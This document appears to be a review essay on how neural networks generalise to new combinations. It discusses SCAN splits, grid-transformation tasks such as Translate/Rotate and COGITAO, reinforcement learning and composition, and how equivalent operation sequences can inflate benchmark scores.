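In the test that gave 98.43%, training included "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right", so the network only had to use another verb in the same pattern. In the test that gave 2.46%, training included "walk right" and "walk around left" but never "around right" after a verb, so the network had to work out "around right" from its two words. Including one verb with "around right" in training was enough to bring the score for "jump around right" close to 100%.

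That one verb had about 1,100 training commands. When Loula and colleagues added them a few at a time, accuracy reached about 70% with 64 commands and peaked at 512. They took the gradual rise as a sign that the network was accumulating evidence about particular cases instead of working out a rule. But the curve is an average over five runs, which could make a sudden improvement look gradual. The 2.46% result is better evidence for their view, because this time an unfamiliar word couldn't explain the failure.

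Hupkes and colleagues describe a follow-up in which convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN. However, the convolutional networks made unsystematic errors, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

### Translating word by word

Bastings and colleagues also questioned the high scores. A SCAN command mostly translates piece by piece, so a network can move through the command and output the actions for each word, with a little counting for "twice" and "thrice". It doesn't need to keep track of its earlier output.

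To check this, the researchers removed the connections that fed each network's previous action back into it. The cut-down networks still scored 100% on the random split, and they scored 92.0% and 90.8% on "turn left", higher than the full versions. The researchers then tested networks on NACS (SCAN backwards), in which the network receives the actions and must write a command that would produce them. This requires memory, because the right next word can depend on whether the network has already written "around". On the random split of NACS, the cut-down networks fell to 61.1% and 51.2%, while the full versions scored 99.8%. On "turn left", the cut-down networks scored below 19%.

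Bastings and colleagues concluded that a good SCAN score does not necessarily show strong generalisation. That seems right, though the cut-down networks may not have been taking a shortcut, because translating each piece in turn is close to the correct rule in a language as regular as SCAN. But the same strategy would fail in most real languages, and SCAN cannot distinguish a network limited to this strategy from one that could do more.

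### More verbs, near-perfect scores

Four years later, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, returned to the "jump" split. The original training set has only three verbs in longer commands. They added invented verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same grammar. They kept the test set the same, still included "jump" in training only by itself, and removed other examples to keep the training set from growing. As they added verbs, the accuracy of standard Transformers and LSTMs rose from near zero to near perfect.

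Training on more verbs also brought the network's representation of "jump" closer to those of the other verbs. One plausible reason is that a network can learn three verbs as three special cases, but with a hundred it is easier to learn one way of handling them all.

In a control experiment, Patel and colleagues returned to the original three verbs but changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout. The Transformer still saw "jump" only by itself in training, but it now got almost every longer "jump" command right. It had produced WALK in hundreds of different sequences, and it presumably learned to treat "jump" as another word for "walk". As with "turn left", a network that has seen a word in only one context generalises more easily if it has produced the corresponding action in many.

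### Hidden ability or an easier test?

Patel and colleagues say that earlier work underestimated these networks. Another possibility is that the extra verbs simply made the test easier.

There is a good case for the first reading. Concept distance is the same as before, since "jump twice" is one word away from "walk twice" in either version, and the network still has to use "jump" in combinations it has never seen. The effect is also not limited to one word. With a hundred ordinary verbs and ten that appeared only by themselves, the best Transformer got 94.5% of the test commands right. Around 2,000 training examples were enough for high accuracy if they covered many verbs.

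Other experiments in the same paper support the second reading. The invented verbs helped only if many of them appeared in several longer commands. The networks struggled when most of the verbs appeared in just one longer command each. Larger networks also tended to do worse, probably because they could memorise the training set.

In the most informative experiment, Patel and colleagues trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then continued training it on the original SCAN data. It did very badly on the "jump" test if all its weights could change in the second stage, but was nearly perfect if they froze everything except the parts that represent individual words and choose output actions. So the network had learned a reusable way of handling verbs from the 50-verb data, and retraining all its weights on the original data led it to a solution that did not extend to "jump".

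This suggests that "hidden ability" is only partly right. A standard network can learn the rule, which many people had doubted, but one trained on the original split has not learned it, so a better test would not reveal it. The extra verbs gave the network evidence that the original training set lacked, and in that sense made the task easier.

SCAN's random split therefore overstated what networks could do, because it tested only whether they could join known phrases. The "jump" split understated their ability, since three other verbs were too few for them to learn that "jump" belonged in the same group. Both accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing what the training set contained.

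### Do different benchmarks agree?

If several tests measure composition, they should at least rank networks in roughly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) checked this in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, using six kinds of model and 18 ways of splitting four datasets. The datasets were SCAN, COGS (generated English sentences), and GeoQuery and Spider (both database questions written by people).

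They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For every pair of models, one asks whether both tests favour the same one:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Agreement between two different splits averaged 0.22. With six models, this is like agreeing on the order of nine of the 15 pairs of models, when chance alone would give seven or eight. Repeating the same test with new random starting weights gave an average of only 0.76, so noise explains some of the disagreement between splits, but far from all of it. Of the 153 pairs of splits, 10 reached 0.7, and many of those paired a compositional split with an ordinary random one.

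T5 and BART are both Transformers pretrained on large amounts of text. They scored 82.9% and 78.6% on COGS, but on SCAN's "jump" split T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%. Someone who tested them only on COGS would conclude they were about equally good at composition.

Sun and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the tests define composition, but splits made by the same method on different datasets agreed slightly less (0.32) than splits made by different methods on the same dataset (0.38). For tests of longer examples, agreement between SCAN and GeoQuery was slightly negative (−0.09). Agreement was highest between the two datasets written by people, averaging 0.54.

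Familiar vocabulary also affected scores. When Sun and colleagues replaced some of the words with nonsense strings, the pretrained models' scores dropped sharply, while models trained from scratch were unaffected. Pretraining data already contains many sentences with familiar words such as "jump". The agreement figures are rough because they come from only six models, but they are low enough that a score on one of these datasets is weak evidence for a claim about composition in general.

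### SCAN since 2025

Researchers have already built systems that get nearly everything right on SCAN, usually by adding recombined training examples or designing the network around the task. Ordinary small networks still struggle with the original splits. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) improved the results of a Transformer trained from scratch by rewriting the commands as templates with slots for the changeable words. The Transformer reached 47.8% on the "jump" split and about 20% on "around right".

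Fu and Liu also tested the two language models from their CFQ study on SCAN. On the length split, adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised Llama's score from 11.9% to 23.4% and Qwen's from 18.4% to 22.7%. Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network had reached 20.8% eight years earlier. Llama's answers were often nearly right, with the correct pattern in 92% of positions, but one wrong action in a sequence of 24 or more makes the whole answer wrong. Both models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what the strongest current systems can do.

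Reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to pick its best answer first. With ten attempts at each command, the model trained only by imitation solved 23.8% of commands at least once, and the model also trained with reinforcement learning solved 24.4%. Hardly any commands could be solved only after reinforcement learning.

### Can reinforcement learning teach composition?

That result bears on a wider dispute, which researchers have studied using newer invented languages. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used made-up functions that transform strings of letters. A model that knows the separate functions must predict what a nested combination of them produces. Yuan and colleagues concluded that language models gain new skills through reinforcement learning by composing old ones.

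Other evidence supports them. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a Transformer that learned to rewrite strings of symbols step by step. After reinforcement learning, it solved held-out problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models solved puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations absent from training, though some lopsided arrangements remained difficult.

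Several 2026 papers add the condition that the model must first have seen some composed examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five arithmetic problems helped a great deal if the model had already trained on two-problem chains, but not at all if it had trained only on the separate problems. The paper notes that this result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar contrast for chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. A warm-up on composed examples brought it to about 40% or 48%, depending on the functions used, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% or 61%.

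The method itself suggests why. In the version that Fu and Liu used, the training signal for an attempt is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

where the group is a set of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails and gets zero, no attempt is better than average and the model has nothing to learn from. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, ran into this problem with a language of 119 operations on coloured grids. Their model saw three examples of a grid before and after a transformation and had to write the program responsible. After training on single operations only, it made 512 attempts at each of 500 two-operation tasks and never succeeded. Reinforcement learning from that starting point left it at 1% or less, even with 64 attempts per task.

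A hundred two-operation examples raised the score to 18.3%, excluding one failed training run, and 250 raised it to 33.6%. Reinforcement learning added about two percentage points to the hundred-example model at 64 attempts, but the advantage disappeared at 512. Fu and Liu found the same pattern. Ma and Anand's task may also be harder to start on than the string problems Yuan and colleagues used, because Ma and Anand's model had to discover which operations to combine, whereas Yuan and colleagues named the operations in each problem. That could explain part of the disagreement, but not the result in *Select and Improve*.

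The composed examples also had to require more than one operation. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in this language. When Ma and Anand used a hundred two-operation programs that reduced to a single operation in this way, the model scored 1% or less. When the programs did require two operations but the three grids shown often fitted a simpler program as well, it scored 6.9%.

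## Can a network succeed on new combinations without learning their parts?

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis argue that a network can succeed on new combinations without learning their parts. Their evidence is a network with a built-in bias, which got every held-out combination right when moving coloured shapes across a grid. When they traced where it had copied each pixel from, they found that it moved the background along with the shape. The score is not in doubt, but their conclusion that the network had not learned reusable parts is less certain, because shifting a black background by a few pixels doesn't change the picture, so training could not have discouraged it.

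### Shapes on a grid

The pictures imitate the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about working out how one coloured grid turns into another. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels and has up to four colours. White marks unused space, black marks a canvas of at least 10 by 10 pixels, and a single red or blue shape lies on the canvas, sometimes partly beyond its edge. The network receives a picture and a 0 or 1 that specifies an action, and must produce the resulting picture.

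In the Translate task, the action moves the shape five pixels left or up. In the Rotate task, it turns the shape by 90 or 180 degrees. Each network learned the two tasks separately.

A combination consists of a shape, a colour and an action, with two possible values for each. The size and position of the shape vary at random, as does the size of the canvas. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis divided the eight combinations in the same way as Okawa and colleagues' cube, with test sets at concept distances 1 and 2. A further test set at distance 0 contains new pictures of the training combinations. Arranged by object, the layout looks like this:

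| Object | Commoner action | Rarer action |
|---|---|---|
| first shape, first colour | training | training |
| second shape, first colour | training | test, distance 1 |
| first shape, second colour | training | test, distance 1 |
| second shape, second colour | test, distance 1 | test, distance 2 |

One action occurs in three of the four training combinations. The other occurs in only one, so it appears with a single kind of object. The object in the last row doesn't occur in training at all.

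Choosing different training combinations would not avoid this. A test combination at distance 2 must have none of its three neighbours in training, so with three two-valued attributes, each of its values can appear in only one training combination. Researchers could show the rarer action more often, but not with more kinds of objects. As with SCAN's "jump" split, a network that fails may have had too little evidence that the rarer action applies to every object.

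An output counts as correct only if all 1,024 pixels match. A network that got each pixel right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 36% of the pictures right.

### Six networks

Three of the networks are standard designs: a convolutional network, a Transformer and a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

*Im-Promptu* (Dedhia, Chang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the fourth, an object-centric model. The model divides a picture among several "slots", lists of numbers that compete over a few rounds to account for different parts of the scene. Ideally, each slot describes one object. The model learns from analogies. It is given a picture before and after a change, and must make the same change to another picture. The researchers trained it on single changes, such as a new wall colour, and tested it on several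 changes at once. They found that slots were especially important for such combinations, while models that packed the whole picture into one list of numbers did poorly.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed the other two networks. Both end in a pointer layer, which links positions in the input picture to positions in the output and copies the colours across. The free pointer network computes each link's horizontal and vertical coordinates independently. The restricted pointer network selects a column first and then a row within it, which biases it towards moving whole rows and columns together.

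Some simple geometry shows why this bias should help with one task and not the other. Let (x, y) be a pixel's column and row, measured from the centre of the shape when the shape rotates. Each output pixel must then take its colour from this position in the input:

- Move five pixels left: (x + 5, y)
- Turn by 180 degrees: (−x, −y)
- Turn by 90 degrees: (y, −x) or (−y, x), depending on the direction

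Moving left keeps every column together. A half turn reverses the order of the rows and columns, which is still possible by moving whole rows and columns. A quarter turn makes columns into rows, so in general no rearrangement of whole rows or columns can produce it.

### One perfect score

The first version of the study, from 2025, covered five of the networks. The 2026 revision added the object-centric model and a numerical measure of how pixels move, and reached the same overall conclusion.

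On Translate, the restricted pointer network got every picture right at all three distances, after fewer than ten passes through the training data. The free pointer network levelled off at about 80% and did slightly worse at distance 2 than at distance 1. At distance 1, the Transformer reached about 40%, while the convolutional network and the perceptron stayed at or below 10%. None of the four networks without pointers got any distance-2 pictures right, although the three standard ones had mastered the training combinations, the convolutional network within two passes.

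No network generalised to any useful degree on Rotate. The two pointer networks solved part of the distance-1 test, and the standard networks did worse than they did on Translate.

The comparison between the pointer networks is imperfect. The free network needs more weights in its copying layer, so the researchers cut its last processing layer from 256 units to 32 to keep the two networks the same size. They acknowledge that this hurt its results. They also tried much larger versions of both networks on Rotate, with up to about 80 million weights instead of 4.4 million, and the free network then did very slightly better than the restricted one at distance 1. The restriction helped on Translate but hardly mattered on Rotate, where neither network did well.

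### What the wrong answers look like

At distance 1 on Translate, almost all of the convolutional network's wrong pictures showed the right object moved the wrong way. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis infer that the network copied the object's shape and colour from the input but applied the movement that this kind of object had made in training. A network that had memorised action-object pairs would make this error. Ahn and colleagues' video models made the same kind of mistake when they recognised an object and predicted its usual verb.

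But memorised pairs can't explain all of these errors. In two of the three distance-1 combinations, a familiar object has to make the rarer movement. In the third, a new object has to make the more common movement. If the three are equally frequent, a network that failed only because it repeated familiar pairs would still have got the third right and scored about 33%. The convolutional network scored 10% or less. This also counts against a simple preference for the more common movement, which would have given about 33% too.

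The Transformer's errors were different. It usually carried out the correct action on something close to the correct object, with a few pixels missing or added. At distance 2 some pixels also had the wrong colour, which never happened at distance 1. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis accept that such near misses suggest that the network has at least partly separated the object from the action, but they conclude that none of the networks formed proper compositional features. That seems too strong for the Transformer. Although it scored zero at distance 2, it often got the movement right for an object it had never seen.

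The perceptron mostly produced pictures that did not resemble the correct ones. The pointer networks can only copy, so they never introduced a wrong colour. On Translate, the free pointer network typically lost or added a few pixels. On Rotate, both pointer networks scattered pixels around where the shape should have been.

The object-centric model did very poorly at distances 1 and 2 on both tasks. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also tabulated its errors by action, and it made about three times as many on leftward moves as on upward ones. The make-up of the tests explains part of this gap. The table covers about 1,920 leftward moves and 1,075 upward ones, so a model that was equally bad at both would make about 1.8 times as many errors on leftward moves. These totals are close to what one would get by pooling three test sets of equal size when "left" is the rarer action in training, because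 the rarer training action is more common in the held-out combinations.

This model was also the only one that failed to master the training combinations. The researchers kept its settings almost identical to those of Dedhia and colleagues, which they considered fairer than tuning it themselves. But if a network cannot reliably handle its training combinations, its failure on new ones is weak evidence about whether slots help with composition.

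### Tracing the pixels

A pointer layer makes it possible to see where every output pixel came from. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis reasoned that a network with a concept of a shape should move the shape's pixels and leave the canvas alone. They measured this with two scores:

object score = average of |expected − actual displacement|² over the shape's pixels / D

canvas score = average of |0 − actual displacement|² over the black pixels / D

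D is the average of |random − actual displacement|² over all these pixels, where the random displacements come from shuffling the pixels' positions. A score of 0 means the pixels moved exactly as they should, and a score near 1 means the network did no better than shuffling.

The object scores were mostly good, except for the free network on Rotate. The canvas scores were mostly around 0.5, even for the restricted network on Translate, which had got every picture right. The researchers took this as evidence that the copying layer had not learned the concept of a coloured shape.

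To check the measure, they wrote a program that finds the shape, moves it according to the rule and records every displacement. Its canvas score was 0 on all six test sets, and its object score was 0 on Translate and at most 0.005 on Rotate. This confirms that a program that treats the shape as an object gets a good score, but it does not show that a network with a bad score lacks the concept.

### Does it matter where the black pixels come from?

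Suppose a row of ten pixels is all black except for a blue one at position 8, which has to move five places to the left. One program finds the blue pixel, puts it at position 3 and fills the gap with black. Another copies positions 6 to 10 onto positions 1 to 5 and makes the rest black. Both produce the same row. Training compares only the output colours with the correct colours, so it cannot select one program over the other, even though only the first gets a perfect canvas score.

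The canvas score therefore measures where the black pixels come from, which the training data leave open. Their sources appear to be rather haphazard. If the random shuffle stays within the canvas, shifting everything by five pixels would give a canvas score of about 0.43 on a 10 by 10 canvas, but only about 0.16 on a 20 by 20 one. On most canvases, a score of 0.5 means that the black pixels came from more scattered places than a plain shift would require, which is unsurprising if any black pixel will do.

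On Rotate, the restricted network had a good canvas score at distances 1 and 2, where it kept the canvas almost still, but it moved whole rows and columns and failed the task. A network can also get a perfect result with a poor canvas score.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis have a reasonable point. A person who sees a blue square move to the left doesn't think of the whole scene as scrolling, and a network that represented objects would probably not need to shuffle the background. But this inference is uncertain because the measure covers only the final copying layer. An earlier layer might distinguish shape from canvas even if the last layer doesn't use that distinction.

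A patterned background would make the measure more informative, because copying a background pixel from the wrong place would then change the picture. Adding a second shape that has to stay still would also help, because a network that moved whole lines would move that shape too, which would lower its ordinary accuracy score.

### Is moving a line a reusable part?

The restricted network's success looks less impressive because copying simplifies the problem. A pointer network copies colours from the input, so it never has to represent "blue" or "square", and moving a red shape is much the same task for it as moving a blue one. The distance-2 combination differs from the training data in two of the attributes the researchers defined, but the network may only need to apply a familiar movement to another pattern of pixels.

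The network still had to learn what the 0 and the 1 mean, and then apply the rarer action, which it had seen with one kind of object, to every other kind. The convolutional network failed to do this. A rule for moving lines is also general, since it works for any shape, colour and position. By Hupkes and colleagues' argument, a model that succeeds outside its training data must be using some parts and some rule. Here the parts may be lines of pixels rather than shapes.

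Dimitriadis and Samothrakis set a higher standard. They expect a compositional system to generalise on many kinds of task, not just the one its designers had in mind, and to have a fairly small number of internal features that work like reusable symbols. They consider the failure on Rotate evidence that the restricted network does not meet this standard. But each network learned Rotate from scratch, so the failure shows only that the same bias does not help with learning a different task, not whether anything the network learned on Translate could be reused. A more direct test would be to train the network on "left" and "up" separately and then ask for both in succession. The study has no combined actions, which the researchers list as a limitation.

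By the definition used here, the perfect score is largely non-compositional, because the designers supplied the rule for moving pixels and the network did not learn it from data. The evidence is the network's design and the contrast with Rotate, and the displacement measure adds little.

### COGITAO: combining the operations

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025) tests the combined actions that are missing from the Translate and Rotate tasks. The program generates grid puzzles from 28 operations, such as moving, rotating, cropping, recolouring or duplicating a shape. It can apply them in sequences of any length, and there are about 17 million possible sequences of five operations. It draws on 23,000 ready-made shapes, so unfamiliar objects are much less of an obstacle than in a study with two shapes and two colours.

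The network receives a grid and a code that lists the operations in order. In one experiment, training covered moving up, rotating by 90 degrees and mirroring, separately and in pairs, but never moving up together with rotating. The test used that pair. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained four networks, each with about a million weights, on 100,000 examples per experiment. The networks were a standard Transformer, one adapted to grids, one that can apply the same layer repeatedly, and a diffusion-based language model. As in the Translate study, an answer counted as correct only if every pixel was right.

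| Training data | Test | Accuracy on seen sequences | Accuracy on held-out sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| single operations and pairs | held-out pair | 16.5% to 81.0% | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| pairs only | held-out pair | 17.8% to 79.0% | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| single operations and pairs | sequences of three | 29.4% to 84.1% | 4.0% to 8.3% |

More training did not help, nor did up to a million examples or networks of up to 25 million weights. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues conclude that these designs cannot compose. But each experiment used only three of the generator's 28 operations, so each operation was combined with very few others. Patel and colleagues got standard networks to pass SCAN's "jump" test by adding more verbs, not more examples of the same ones. The COGITAO experiments increased the number of examples and weights but not the variety of operations, so it is unknown whether more variety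 would have helped here too.

The grid-adapted Transformer got between 30% and 51% of the held-out pairs right when all the operations were movements, but almost none when they were moving, rotating and mirroring. Movements are also easier than rotations to learn on their own. From 1,000 examples of a single operation, a convolutional network reached 100% on moving a shape up but only 5.7% on rotating it. With 10,000 examples, the standard Transformer reached 100% on moving and was still at 0% on rotating. Part of the gap between Translate and Rotate may therefore reflect the difficulty of rotation itself, which concept distance does not account for.

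The networks may not have learned general versions of the single operations either. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained networks on one operation with shapes of up to 5 by 5 pixels, then tested the same operation on shapes of 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 pixels. Accuracy fell from 58–92% to 23–27%. If a network can rotate only small shapes, it has little it can reuse when rotation is combined with another operation.

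### Stubborn answers

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues introduced a measure called stubbornness to find out what the networks did when they failed. It is the percentage of test outputs that match what a training sequence would have produced. A high value means the network often repeated a familiar sequence when the code required a new one, much as the convolutional network on Translate repeated familiar movements.

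Stubbornness varied widely between runs with the same score, so runs that score zero can fail in quite different ways. In the experiment with moving, rotating and mirroring, the grid-adapted Transformer got almost no held-out pairs right under any of four training schedules, but its stubbornness was 12%, 17%, 0% and 73%. Under the last schedule, most errors repeated a training sequence, while under the others the network mostly produced something that matched neither the right answer nor any training sequence.

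An output can count as both correct and stubborn. In the movement-only experiment with sequences of three, one training schedule gave 17.8% accuracy and 88.8% stubbornness. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 6.6% of the outputs must have been both correct and obtainable from a training sequence. Some of the "new" sequences did not require a new function, since moving up, down and then left usually has the same result as moving left. A network could get these sequences right by producing the output of a training sequence.

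### Larger models

Small networks trained from scratch may be a poor guide to what large pretrained models can do. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues gave several such large models five worked examples in the prompt and then a new grid. When the prompt named the operations, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 problems with a pair of operations shown in the examples, 14 of 50 with a new pair and 24 of 50 with deeper new sequences. OpenAI's o3 solved 19, 4 and 6. These 2025 models did much better on new pairs than the small networks did, but still much worse than on pairs shown in the examples. The new pairs were absent from the prompt but may have been in the models' training data.

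*PotARCin* (2026) reports that proprietary models solve 84% to 89% of the puzzles in ARC's public training set but do worse on newly made ones.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence about what happens inside such models. The study generated 1,600 new grid tasks, each combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action on them, and examined the internal representations of several open reasoning models. In these representations, tasks with the same kind of action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, formed clusters even when their rules and scenes were very different. This clustering is closer to a reusable action than anything Dimitriadis and Samothrakis found in their pointer networks.

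But a cluster shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to work out the answer. The best model solved 63.5% of the test grids, but it solved all ten of a task's grids in fewer than 24% of the tasks. If it had a reliable rule for each task, it would less often solve some of a task's grids and miss others. Two models that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch averaged 17.6% and 7.4% of the test grids.

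### New combinations without the old names

A network can also have some success on new combinations without visibly reusing the parts. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, trained two small networks to perform grid operations together. The "speaker" receives a few examples of a transformation and produces a message of eight invented symbols. The "executor" receives only the message and a new grid, and must apply the transformation to that grid.

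Capone first checked which held-out combinations were really new. Training included rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of the grids, and many sequences of operations have the same effect as shorter or different ones. Of 212 held-out pairs of operations, only 6 produced a transformation that training had not covered. Of 300 held-out sequences of three operations, 100 did, so the test of composition used those 100.

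The executor got 19.1% of these new triples entirely right when training adjusted the speaker directly from the executor's errors, and 15.8% when the speaker learned only from whether the executor had succeeded. These scores are modest, but the messages mattered, since the executor's accuracy on held-out pairs dropped to about 1% when it received a message meant for a different problem.

The message for a pair of operations, such as "rotate, then recolour", almost never contained the message for either operation on its own. It did so in 4% of cases with reward and 2% with direct adjustment, compared with about 1% by chance. Capone concludes that both codes "compose by some other route".

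This does not settle whether the networks learned parts. The executor may be able to recover parts that are not visible in the message, as with van Gelder's number code for logical formulas. Searching the messages for familiar names would miss them, just as tracing black pixels can miss a concept of a shape that the copying layer does not need.

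## Can an unseen sequence of operations be a function the network already knows?

Yes, and this can easily happen by accident. Adding 2 to a number and then 3 gives the same result as adding 3 and then 2, and most of the held-out pairs of operations in Capone's grid study similarly computed the same function as something in training. Pruthi and colleagues use the term composition equivalence for cases where two different sequences of operations compute the same function from input to output. They argue that it explains most of the apparent success of direct models, which learn to give only the final answer. Step-by-step models, which also learn to write out the result of each operation, rely on it much less.

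### Filter, mode and sort

Three of the operations in the study show how this works. Filter keeps the vowels of a string in their original order. Mode returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one if there is a tie. Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order. Suppose a direct model has trained on "filter, mode, sort", and the test asks for "mode, sort, filter":

| Input | Filter, then mode, then sort | Mode, then sort, then filter |
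|---|---|---|
| banana | aaa → a → a | a → a → a |
| bubble | ue → e → e | b → b → nothing |

On "banana", the model can get the new sequence right by giving the answer it learned for the old one, without knowing what any of the three operations does by itself. The old sequence's answer is wrong for "bubble". The two sequences agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, and also when the string has no vowels, because both then return nothing.

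Formally, sequences F and G are equivalent on a set of inputs S if F(x) = G(x) for every x in S. All the sequences that are equivalent to one another form an equivalence class. To describe a whole test, Pruthi and colleagues calculate the share of test sequences that have an equivalent in training:

δ = (test sequences in the same class as some training sequence) / (all test sequences)

If δ is 0, every test sequence computes a new function. If δ is 1, none does, even though every sequence is new.

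Many sequences agree on some strings and differ on others, as in the example, so the researchers also measured partial agreement. They ran each pair of sequences on 1,000 random inputs and recorded how often the outputs matched. They linked any two sequences that agreed at least 1% of the time and treated each connected group as a class. If F sometimes agrees with G, and G sometimes agrees with H, all three belong to one class even if F and H never agree. In practice, a class is a family of overlapping functions, and agreement within the classes ranged from 1% to 100%.

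### Letter codes and string operations

The study used two sets of six operations. Each operation in one set is a random one-to-one mapping that replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table. Applying these operations in a different order almost always gives a different overall mapping. The study compared the sequences on 1,000 random strings and found no two that computed the same function.

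The other set contains six string operations, including filter, mode and sort. Shift moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet, concatenate joins two strings, and union lists the distinct letters of two strings. These operations often overlap or cancel each other out. For example, concatenate and union give the same result if no letter occurs twice.

Pruthi and colleagues trained small Transformers on 100,000 examples drawn from 80% of the possible sequences and held out the rest for testing. No sequence repeated an operation, so there were 720 possible sequences using all six. An answer counted as correct only if the whole output matched. The models learned the training sequences well, getting every training example right and scoring 90% to 100% when those sequences were applied to new strings.

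On the mappings, direct models scored exactly zero on held-out sequences of every length from two to six, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. On the string operations, direct models did well, particularly with four or more operations. A Transformer with four times as many layers showed the same pattern.

To find out whether equivalence caused the difference, the researchers varied δ on the string operations by swapping members of each class between the training and test sets. The size of the test set stayed the same. These are the results for direct models and sequences of six operations:

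| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained language model from Google, followed the same trend after fine-tuning (further training on the task).

The rise is not proportional. A model that scored 78% on sequences with an equivalent in training and zero on all others would have scored 39% at the halfway point, but the actual score was 10%. Having an equivalent is evidently not enough. Pruthi and colleagues point out that some classes have only four to six members, which may give a model too little to learn from.

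The near-zero score at the top of the table may have another cause, because sequences in the same class tend to look alike. In one class the researchers examined, most sequences ended with union followed by concatenate. Keeping such a class out of training removes much of the evidence about how that ending works, so a model could fail because the ending is unfamiliar. The mappings are better evidence, because direct models also scored zero on them with an ordinary random split. But arbitrary letter tables might be harder to combine than string operations, so the two experiments make a stronger case together than either does alone.

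### How much agreement counts as equivalence?

A 1% threshold is low, but a higher one leaves near-equivalents in the test. Consider "filter, mode, sort" and "mode, sort, filter" again, with six different letters chosen at random as input. Every letter ties for most frequent, so mode returns the alphabetically first. The two sequences agree when that letter is a vowel (34.8% of strings) or when the string has no vowels (23.6%), which adds up to 58.4% of the time. With a threshold of 75%, they would no longer be linked directly, so one could be in training while the other appeared in the test as a supposedly new function.

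Pruthi and colleagues repeated the experiment with five thresholds:

| Agreement required | Accuracy when no test sequence has an equivalent | Accuracy when all have one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

By the 95% standard, a direct model appears to get 84% of entirely new functions right. By the 1% standard, it gets 4%. A strict definition of equivalence therefore makes for a lenient test. A benchmark designer who removed only exact duplicates would still measure mostly the reuse of familiar functions. (The 1% row differs somewhat from the earlier table, which used the same threshold, so individual figures are accurate only to within several percentage points.)

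### Operations that do nothing

Researchers often pad short sequences with an identity operation, which returns its input unchanged, so that all sequences have the same length. Moving the identity operation doesn't change the function a sequence computes, so six mappings and one identity operation give 5,040 orders but only 720 functions, each written in seven ways. If 20% of these orders are randomly assigned to the test set, the chance that all six equivalents of a test sequence are also assigned there is about 0.2⁶, or 1 in 16,000, so almost every test sequence computes the same function as a training sequence.

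Direct models that scored zero on the mappings without padding were nearly perfect with it. Training had to include about four or five of a function's seven versions before the models could handle the rest.

Pruthi and colleagues use this to reinterpret an earlier study, *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). Ramesh and colleagues gave Transformers sequences with five positions, each holding one of four mappings or an identity operation, which makes 3,125 possible sequences. A direct model trained on 2,000 of them scored 66%. Ramesh and colleagues called this a failure, but it is far above the zero that Pruthi and colleagues found. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the score was higher because the average included the training sequences and because padding with identity operations made some sequences equivalent.

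The published numbers support the first reason. Ramesh and colleagues scored each output symbol separately, and there were only ten symbols, so guessing would give about 10%. If a model memorised a share f of all sequences and guessed on the rest, its average score would be

f × 100% + (1 − f) × 10%

| Training sequences (of 3,125) | Expected from memorising and guessing | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
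| 100 | 12.9% | 9% |
| 500 | 24.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 38.8% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 67.6% | 66% |

Memorising and guessing would account for all four scores, so equivalents aren't needed to explain them. Padding probably created no exact equivalents in this experiment anyway, because each position had its own four mappings and a mapping could not swap positions with an identity operation. Padding did create duplicates in another of the experiments, but that one tested step-by-step models. Its five positions shared the same four mappings, so only 1,365 of the 3,125 sequences were distinct.

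### Direct models that do compute new functions

Another result from the 2024 study contradicts Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that direct models need shared equivalents to generalise to new sequences. Ramesh and colleagues trained a direct model on pairs consisting of one of 25 letter mappings and one of 25 rearrangements, which change the order of the symbols. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, the model averaged 99% across all of them, so it must have scored at least about 98% on the other 375.

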